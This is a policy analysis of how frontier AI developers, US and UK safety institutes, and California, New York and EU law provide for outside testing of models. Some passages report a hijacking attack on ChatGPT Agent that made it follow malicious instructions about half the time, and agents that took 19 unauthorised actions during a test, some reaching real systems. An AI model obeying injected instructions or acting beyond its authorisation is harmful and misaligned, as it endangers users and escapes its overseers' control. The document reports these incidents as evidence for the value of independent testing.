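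Once a model is dangerous without its safeguards, the public's safety depends on how well those safeguards work. Meta promises to give enough evidence to justify its rating of the remaining risk, so outside experts can at least criticise its reasoning. They could have downloaded the weights of a Llama model and tried to break its safeguards themselves, but they need Meta's cooperation to test Muse Spark 1.1 without its safeguards. Under the framework, Meta decides when outside testing is appropriate.

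## Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere

Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere are further behind the leading developers than xAI and Meta, so they have a better case for accepting less scrutiny. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon promise outsiders about as much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do. Both commit to publishing safety results, a commitment that Google's framework doesn't include. Nvidia and Cohere focus less on severe risks, and their frameworks lack several parts that an outsider would need to check them.

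The table compares the main clauses of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which dates from February 2025.

| Kind of scrutiny | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing | Engages third parties "in ways that are appropriate to the risk profile of the model" | Works with "specialized firms and academics" on risks that call for expert knowledge |
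| Sharing with governments | Reports on dangerous capabilities when regulation requires it or Microsoft thinks it appropriate | Works with governments to understand threats, with no promise to share a model's results |
| Public reporting | Will publish a model's capabilities, limitations, relevant test results and risk rating | Will publish information about its safety evaluation "in connection with the launch" |
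| Checking compliance | Internal audit and board oversight | Internal governance programme and senior leadership |

### When Microsoft brings in outsiders

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later, partly to match new laws. Microsoft first puts its most advanced models through a quick screening, which it calls a leading indicator assessment. Staff run benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering and autonomous planning. They repeat the screening at several stages of training, before release, and then at least every six months.

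If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft assesses in more depth how much the model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack, and how much expert work it can do by itself. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical in each area. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards until its rating falls to medium or low. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it can't find adequate safeguards.

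Outside evaluators test a model only at the deeper stage, so a model that doesn't stand out in the screening can reach customers without anyone outside Microsoft having examined it. The screening could also miss a specialized model, such as one trained heavily on computer security that is unremarkable at general reasoning but very good at breaking into networks. Microsoft says general benchmarks are currently the most useful early warning, and that it intends to screen more directly for dangerous abilities as tests improve.

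Even at the deeper stage, Microsoft decides how far to involve outsiders. Sometimes they can query the model, and sometimes they only review tests that Microsoft's own staff have run. Internal experts independent of the team that built the model make this decision, which is a sensible precaution because the builders have the most to lose from a bad result. Microsoft will disclose how outsiders took part "where applicable".

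Microsoft has added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities, but it hasn't set risk levels for either. An outsider who tested a model for manipulation would therefore have no threshold to compare the results with.

The framework also covers some models that Microsoft didn't create, which matters because Microsoft sells access to other developers' models through Azure, its cloud service. If Microsoft retrains another company's model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, it must screen the result. When it doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations. Lighter changes don't trigger a new screening under this rule, even though a small amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

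Microsoft's promise to publish each model's risk classification is the most useful to the public, because it gives readers a definite conclusion that they can compare with the test results and dispute. However, Microsoft sets no deadline and may withhold commercially sensitive information without saying so.

### What Microsoft published about its own models

In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026), the division that builds the company's MAI models, described MAI-Thinking-1 in a technical report. The model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 87.7% and 52.8% on two programming tests, LiveCodeBench v6 and SWE-Bench Pro, respectively.

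Microsoft screens for these kinds of ability, but it says it will use only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, and two of the three tests are now too easy to qualify. The scores are also little evidence of whether the model could help with a biological weapon. To judge that, an outsider needs to know the risk ratings, the tests behind them and who ran those tests. Much of a model card is written for other readers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, for example, opens with the commercial benefits of buying the model through Azure, such as unified billing.

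Outside testing would be especially valuable for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Microsoft's cybersecurity model, because finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The quality and performance section of Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* cites public benchmarks and "extensive internal evaluations", both of which Microsoft can run alone. Microsoft also monitors and controls how people use the model within a system codenamed MDASH. This should make misuse harder, but outsiders can't tell how much harder unless someone independent tries to get around the controls.

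The screening matters more as Microsoft's range of models grows. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced several more in November.

Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI. Microsoft's framework mentions collaboration with governments only in general terms and doesn't promise to give any institute access to models, so the company could end the agreement without breaking the framework.

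### Why a security certificate isn't a compliance review

Microsoft says its framework is subject to "independent internal audit and board oversight". It also points to a catalogue of product certificates, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Companies often mention such checks when describing how they hold themselves to account, but neither internal audits nor certificates substitute for a compliance review.

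Internal auditors are employees who don't report to the team they check. They may see more than an outside auditor would, since they already have access to company systems and know where to look. But Microsoft employs them and doesn't promise to publish what they find.

To get a certificate, a company opens its records to an independent outside auditor, who compares its practices with a published standard. ISO 27001, like the SOC 2 evaluations that xAI cites, concerns information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks. An auditor working to that standard might well ask whether staff follow the company's procedures.

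An auditor checks a company against a standard, whereas a compliance reviewer checks it against the promises in its safety framework. If Microsoft skipped one of its six-monthly screenings, an information security auditor could confirm that only authorised staff can reach the model's weights and issue the certificate without noticing. A compliance reviewer would ask for the dated results of each screening and find one missing.

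Large technology companies already let outsiders read confidential records regularly to obtain certificates, because their business customers insist on it. This weakens the excuse that confidentiality prevents compliance reviews. A compliance reviewer would need different expertise and would need to see more sensitive material about models, but companies already have the practical arrangements, such as confidentiality agreements and supervised access to documents.

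### What Amazon promises

Amazon has a simpler process than Microsoft. Before deployment, it will test every frontier model it develops for the most the model can do, and then test whether its safeguards are adequate. It has set one threshold in each of three areas:

- **Weapons.** The model could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
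- **Cyberattacks.** The model could enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **AI research.** The model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon counts only help beyond what people can already get from public research and tools.

Amazon says, without the usual hedges, that it works with specialised firms and academics to red-team its models for risks that require particular expertise. But this is one item in a list of methods, and Amazon doesn't say that outsiders will test each model or cover each area. In its voluntary report to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says more loosely that it uses independent expertise "where appropriate".

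Amazon's commitments about working with governments are vaguer. It says it will work with them to keep its thresholds up to date, and it describes forums run by government agencies as an opportunity to share findings about its models. A government couldn't use either statement to demand a particular test result.

Amazon checks its own compliance with its safety framework. Staff must tell senior leaders when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, and those leaders must approve the safeguards before release. The framework's governance rules don't provide for an outside reviewer. METR commented on the framework while Amazon was writing it, which may have improved the rules but doesn't show whether Amazon follows them.

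Amazon also said it would revisit the framework at least once a year. No later version appears to be public, and Amazon still cited the 2025 text in a safety paper in January 2026.

### How outsiders assessed two Nova models

Amazon has published more about outside assessment of its models than its framework requires. It released the technical report on Nova Premier, then its most capable model, on 30 April 2025 (Amazon, 2025). *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) gave the detailed safety results in July and concluded that the model was safe to release. The researchers all worked for Amazon, but they enlisted two outside organisations, Nemesys Insights for the weapons evaluations and METR for those on AI research.

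Nemesys chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each of Nova Premier's responses without knowing one another's scores, and possibly without other information that could have biased them. The model directly answered 78 prompts, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely not answer. Amazon reports that the model failed to refuse 61% of all prompts in that category. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

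Nemesys concluded from what the paper calls a limited exploratory analysis that Nova Premier routinely displayed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the threshold in biology. Amazon deserves credit for publishing this uncomfortable result, but the paper's summary is more reassuring than the evidence. It states that outside reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, yet the prompts Nemesys chose covered only biological threats, and Amazon's own security teams, rather than either organisation, assessed cyberattacks.

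METR worked from records that Amazon supplied, including full transcripts of six machine-learning research tasks and logs of simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. METR rescored the research tasks by hand and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. It judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for AI research.

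Even without direct access to the model, METR also noticed that Amazon's safety filters had been running during the simulations. It recommended repeating some tests without the filters, since a model that is blocked or holding back can look less capable than it is.

Amazon (2025) launched the Nova 2 family in December 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 January 2026, was more ambitious than the previous assessment and included a study that Nemesys ran with nearly 800 participants. Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the overall weapons threshold, but Nemesys found that it gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. In response, Amazon added filters and monitoring for those subjects.

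Readers can't judge how serious this finding was, because Amazon didn't publish the size of the effect or explain how Nemesys designed the study. Amazon also treats the results in the other areas as confirmation that its safeguards work, but a low score can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge, and the published summary doesn't separate the two explanations.

Amazon printed METR's assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite in METR's own words. METR agreed that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for AI research, and said it had reached this view "based primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us". Amazon had given it transcripts, benchmark scores and information to help rule out that poor testing had hidden the model's real ability. Elsewhere in the paper, Krishna and colleagues call METR and Nemesys "independent auditors" and again state that outside reviewers agreed the model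 was safe to release. But METR's statement covers only one of the three areas and relies mainly on Amazon's evidence.

The paper doesn't say whether Amazon repeated the simulations with filters off, as METR had recommended for Nova Premier. Amazon again ran the hands-on hacking tests itself.

Both papers came out after the models. Amazon could argue that publishing weeks later still counts as "in connection with the launch", but customers had to decide whether to use the models before they could read the full results. Amazon also says it will publish safety reports on later Nova models when they become generally available. A model available only to selected customers might therefore go longer without a report.

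Amazon released its latest model, Ergo, with open weights on 1 December 2026, so customers can run it on their own hardware (Amazon, 2026). Amazon had justified releasing the earlier Nova 2.0 Lite partly by pointing to content filters and continuous monitoring. Neither protects copies of Ergo that people run themselves, so any argument that Ergo is safe has to be based on what it can do without them.

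### Nvidia, Cohere and G42

Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and Cohere sells AI models to businesses. METR observes that both companies emphasise risks specific to particular uses, rather than only catastrophic ones. Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms are more likely to affect Cohere's customers than a biological attack is, but a framework built around them does little to help outsiders check whether a model could threaten thousands of lives.

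Nvidia lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination among the possible risks. It adjusts its risk categories to a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy.

In December 2025, METR checked twelve published frameworks for nine common elements and found five in Nvidia's and four in Cohere's. METR didn't list either company as having capability thresholds, rules on how often to test, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. Without these, a compliance reviewer would have few definite promises to check. METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, but its definition includes internal oversight, so this doesn't mean outsiders are involved.

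Nvidia gives outsiders another kind of access by releasing models with open weights, so a rival can test them and publish unflattering results. Amazon, for example, included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in its comparison with Ergo. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Nemotron solved 4.1% at the first attempt, compared with 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As with Meta's Llama models, however, outsiders can run such tests only after release.

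Nvidia and Cohere could have covered more subjects in their frameworks, even without a leading model. G42, an Abu Dhabi developer that also lacks one, wrote a framework in which METR found all nine elements, as many as in those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's count measures which subjects a company covers, not how firmly it commits itself.

Some companies have published less than Nvidia and Cohere. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories that had not yet published a safety framework, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Comparing only published frameworks therefore makes weaker developers as a group look more open than they are.

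### Should weaker developers owe less scrutiny?

Microsoft argues for proportionate scrutiny in its framework. It wants to identify highly capable models early "without imposing requirements on less capable models", many of which it has designed for speed and efficiency. This is reasonable up to a point. A study with 800 participants would be a poor use of money for a model that can barely complete a programming task. It would also occupy specialists who could be testing a stronger model, and few people can safely assess a model's help with weapons.

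The cost of an outside review may be a real burden for Cohere, but it is a weaker argument against review for Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which are among the richest companies in the world. If they want less scrutiny, they have to argue that their models pose less risk.

One reply is that a model can be dangerous without being the best. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was also part of the outside testing of GPT-5. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1%. Answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen, and Amazon found that the model was below its threshold. Even so, a "Lite" model from a second-tier developer outscored specialists in a field where mistakes could be catastrophic.

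Weaker developers also catch up quickly. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but remained well behind their successors. Amazon chose and ran these tests, and doing well on software tasks doesn't prove that a model is skilled at biology. Still, if the leaders' previous models needed outside testing, it's hard to see why a similarly capable model should need none just because the leaders have since released better ones.

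Defenders of lighter scrutiny can argue that a weaker model adds little danger because criminals would use a stronger one anyway, but this holds only if the stronger model is as easy to misuse. A leading developer may block dangerous requests and ban suspicious users, so criminals could prefer a less capable model with poor safeguards. Microsoft takes the argument into account by considering how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with open weights.

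The most important objection is that outsiders can't know a model is weak until someone tests it. The developer may have used tests that were too easy or missed a whole area of risk. Amazon's automated tests of Nova 2.0 Lite mainly covered biology and chemistry, and only the Nemesys study revealed that the model could help with a radiological attack. If Amazon had skipped outside testing because the model was only a "Lite" version, it might not have added the extra safeguards.

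Proportionality is therefore a better reason to vary the depth of outside testing than to skip it. METR's review of Amazon's transcripts was far less demanding than its work inside Anthropic but still produced useful advice. A developer could have an outsider check the initial screening of each major model, and pay for a large study only if the results are close to a threshold or hard to interpret. Microsoft could start by publishing its screening scores, so others could rerun the public benchmarks and see whether they agree that a model needs no further study.

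## Testing agreements with the US and UK governments

Governments get most of their early access to AI models through voluntary agreements that are separate from companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the US institute, CAISI, test models before release, but none promises this in its framework. The agreements are mostly unpublished, so outsiders have to infer their terms from announcements and press reports.

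### What the US institute receives

The first two agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, part of the federal standards agency NIST, was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would each give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) described both agreements as not legally binding, so a company that withheld a model would have risked little more than embarrassment.

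Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The 2024 announcement was mostly about making models safer, while the 2026 one emphasises national security and includes understanding "the state of international AI competition" among its aims.

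CAISI can test a model before release and assess it again afterwards. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which private testers can rarely offer. A company or non-profit, for example, may have no lawful way to check whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct.

Staff from other parts of government can join the tests through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories among the taskforce's founding members. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, and CAISI had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

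The announcements don't specify how long before release CAISI gets a model. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gives a time frame, but for a separate voluntary scheme. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that under the order, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that gave access only two days beforehand would still be within the terms.

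Another law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, adds that officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. The order rules out any compulsory licence. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed the detailed framework by its August deadline.

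Fortune (2026) reported that officials had asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Test results should then apply to the product people will use. But a developer that learns of a serious fault two weeks before launch has little time to fix it and may already have announced a date.

### How the institutes tested ChatGPT Agent

In 2025, the US and UK institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Each institute examined different dangers. These tests are among the few for which the public knows both what an institute found and what the developer did about it. OpenAI described the results in September 2025, when Anthropic also published an account of its own work with the institutes.

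CAISI looked for ways an attacker could take over the agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker gets the agent to follow malicious instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access during that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

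The UK institute, AISI, tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent, and later GPT-5, to help make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what the safeguards should block. This let testers look for a filter's weak points without having to guess how it worked. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and changes to how it enforced its policies.

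The case is good evidence that government testers can find faults that a capable developer has missed. It also shows the limits of early access, because people were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found the flaws. The public learned about the tests mainly from the company being tested. OpenAI was candid about the attack's success rate, but readers couldn't use its account to check that the repairs worked or find out how many of AISI's reports led to a change. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI says its work with the two companies is voluntary and is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their security, but doesn't list informing the public as a purpose.

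AISI has published more about some later tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* summarises AISI's findings on agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 122 runs of a cybersecurity test between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI recorded 19 actions that it hadn't authorised, and some agents reached real systems outside the test. AISI found no resulting harm. The results were awkward for both the developers and AISI, which ran the tests, and AISI deserves credit for publishing them. They also show that removing a model's safeguards for testing is itself risky, particularly if the model has internet access.

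### Which developers have an agreement

| Developer | US institute (CAISI) | UK institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | Continuing voluntary testing |
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | Continuing voluntary testing |
| Google DeepMind | Announced May 2026 | Research memorandum, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Announced May 2026 | None known |
| xAI | Announced May 2026 | None known |
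| Meta | In negotiation in June 2026 | None known |
| Amazon | None known | None known |
| Nvidia | None known | None known |
| Cohere | None known | None known |

Neither institute publishes a complete list of its agreements, so "none known" doesn't rule out a private arrangement. AISI may also have tested models from companies with no standing agreement. The British arrangements date from the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies agreed there to testing before release, while Politico mentioned only four.

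All three leading developers have a US agreement, compared with two of the six second-tier companies. An agreement requires both the company and the institute to be willing, so the gap may partly reflect CAISI's choices. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. With so little money, it would make sense for CAISI to start with the strongest models. Cohere is Canadian, so it also has less reason than the others to approach Washington first.

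In June 2026 the US government was pressing Meta to accept reviews of its AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among major American developers. Meta had released Muse Spark in April without an agreement in place. This is the clearest known case of a major model reaching the public outside the government's testing arrangements, though Meta had never promised to take part in them.

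A Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz (2026). Neither side appears to have announced a signature since. About two weeks after the spokesperson's statement, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it had rated high risk before safeguards. If Meta still hadn't signed by then, CAISI had no agreed right to test whether those safeguards worked.

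The newer White House scheme may leave out some second-tier developers. Fortune reported that it covers only closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, and that officials hadn't clearly defined either of the last two conditions. Amazon's Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron models have open weights, so they wouldn't qualify, however capable they were. Excluding open models makes little sense for safety, because early testing matters most for models that a developer can't recall.

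Some smaller developers told Fortune they feared that the government's approval would become a mark of quality that only closed models from the largest companies could get. If they are right, a company may lack an agreement because it was shut out, not because it is avoiding scrutiny.

### How access can disappear

Six days after CAISI announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The old link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general page. The department gave no immediate explanation, and The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* cautioned that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the programme had ended. The announcement is online again, and the companies seem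 to have kept their agreements, but for a time outsiders couldn't be sure the agreements still stood because no contract was public.

British access to American models has depended partly on the US government. The two governments had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*). The Trump administration later asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give the institute new models before release. It withdrew that request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Any American model released while the request stood may have missed a British test that its developer would otherwise have allowed.

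AISI couldn't have insisted, because it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but hasn't ruled out a law on testing before release.

CAISI has been unstable. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The government has since renamed the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or tone down the institute's findings to please the industry. Supporters think the move could bring the institute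 more influence and money. Both could be right, and outsiders would find it hard to detect any interference because the institute has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

The newer testing scheme is just as opaque. In September, a month after finalising the framework, the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

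### What an agreement adds to a framework

A testing agreement can give an outsider much more than any framework's clause on governments. In its framework, Google only "aims" to share information with governments, and only about a model that already poses an unmitigated danger. Under its agreement with CAISI, Google can hand over the model itself before anyone knows whether it is dangerous, and government staff can run tests of their own choosing, so they don't have to trust Google's tests or its judgement that the risk is small.

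The advantage of a clause in a framework is that everyone can read it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government, outsiders could see the change by comparing the two versions. If Anthropic and CAISI had agreed that same week to halve the testing time, the public would probably never have found out. The US institute renegotiated its first two agreements without publishing what changed.

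There are good reasons to keep the details of a test confidential. Some findings are too dangerous to publish, and a developer is more likely to hand over an unprotected model if the government can't reveal its trade secrets. But these reasons don't explain why the public can't know that a test took place, how many days it lasted, or whether the developer launched the model before fixing the faults testers found.

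Developers could publish those facts themselves. A framework could promise to offer every major model to a government institute and to state in the system card whether the institute accepted, how long it had to test the model and which safeguards were off during testing. This would require very little of a company, even one that no institute has time to test. Readers could then tell whether a developer is avoiding government testing or still waiting for it.

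## What California, New York and EU law require of both groups

Laws in California, New York and the EU require both leading and second-tier developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, but do much less to make them let outsiders test their models. Developers can't withdraw from these laws the way Anthropic and xAI withdrew voluntary promises in 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The EU has been able to enforce its rules on the most capable models since August, and New York's law, which is similar to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

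### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

Under California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting their affiliates. These companies have four main duties:

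- **A framework.** They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- **A transparency report.** By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information is enough.
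- **Internal-use summaries.** They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
- **Incident reports.** They must tell the same office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

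Eight of the nine companies compared here clearly pass the revenue test, though xAI does so through its owner, SpaceX. Cohere is the least certain to pass. The computing test is harder for outsiders to apply because developers often keep private how much computing they use. The test may also miss some dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

The legal deadline for transparency reports is firmer than Meta's promise to publish "in a timely manner". Google and xAI were weeks late in publishing their cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but the law did not yet apply. A large developer that did the same today would risk a penalty, even if it called the release "experimental". xAI's card for Grok 4.5 was also late, and the company may have missed the legal deadline unless it had already published the required summaries elsewhere.

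Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release. This exception lets a company send an unfinished model to METR without publishing a report first. Meta might also try to use the exception for trials of new models on some of its users, but it would have to argue that evaluation was the main purpose.

The internal-use summaries give a government some information about models that the public may never see. The public can't request the summaries because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a similar report on the internal-use summaries.

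Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### A duty to disclose is not a duty to be tested

A large developer must report the extent to which outsiders evaluated its model, but it can lawfully report that they didn't evaluate it at all. Suppose one company gives three outside groups six weeks with an unprotected version of its model, while another has its own staff run every test. Both comply with SB 53 as long as they describe their testing accurately. A company's framework must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it can state that the company doesn't use them.

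An analysis by the California State Assembly confirms that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Seoul commitments allowed much the same answer with the words "if at all", but under the bill a company that gives no answer faces a penalty.

California's legislators had considered going further. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have subjected developers' risk assessments and safeguards to third-party auditing, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 also required yearly audits of compliance with safety guidelines by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final law doesn't include this requirement.

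Disclosure can still put pressure on a company. If a developer has to write that no outsider tested its model, customers and journalists can ask why, and a rival can advertise that it did better. But the pressure depends on how much detail readers get, and the law doesn't require developers to name the evaluators or say how long they had for testing. Google could therefore continue to describe its testers without naming them.

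California's SB 53 can make a firm promise in a safety framework legally binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty can apply if it makes a false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

This creates an incentive to promise less. xAI removed its numerical limits on dangerous answers six months after the law took effect. Whatever its reasons, the change left the state with fewer precise promises to enforce. A company can also separate its promises from its legal duties. OpenAI, for example, keeps its firmer promises out of the framework it wrote for SB 53. The attorney general could argue that both of OpenAI's frameworks meet the law's broad definition, but it's unclear whether a court would agree.

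To enforce SB 53, the attorney general also has to learn of breaches. The law provides for no routine inspections, so the attorney general relies heavily on employees to report them. Developers may not stop staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents from reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general, or punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Outsiders can find some breaches by comparing a company's framework with its published reports, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of leaving out promised assessments. This comparison can't show whether a company skipped an internal meeting or ran a test badly.

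### New York's version

New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they align the law with California's.

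MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that legislators replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of their own provisions. The original act covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing to train. The amended act sets a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had said it would. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the large companies that California regulates will usually have duties in New York too.

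New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers of frontier models will also have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The maximum penalty is again $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Since New York has largely borrowed California's approach, a company can presumably comply without outside testers.

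The amended act's main addition is to give New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. The department might use this power to specify what a useful disclosure must contain, such as how much time outside evaluators had and which safeguards were turned off. It is less clear whether the department could require companies to hire evaluators.

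### When the EU expects outside evaluation

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer well behind the leaders can therefore still have these duties.

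Companies can show that they comply with EU law by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) contains the strongest requirement for third-party testing in any of these rules. Before selling a model in the EU, signatories must identify its systemic risks, including four specified in the code: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both the company's own staff and qualified, independent outsiders must then evaluate the model for each risk.

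Under the code, evaluators should also get adequate time, information, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods.

There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model has to meet three conditions:

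- The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

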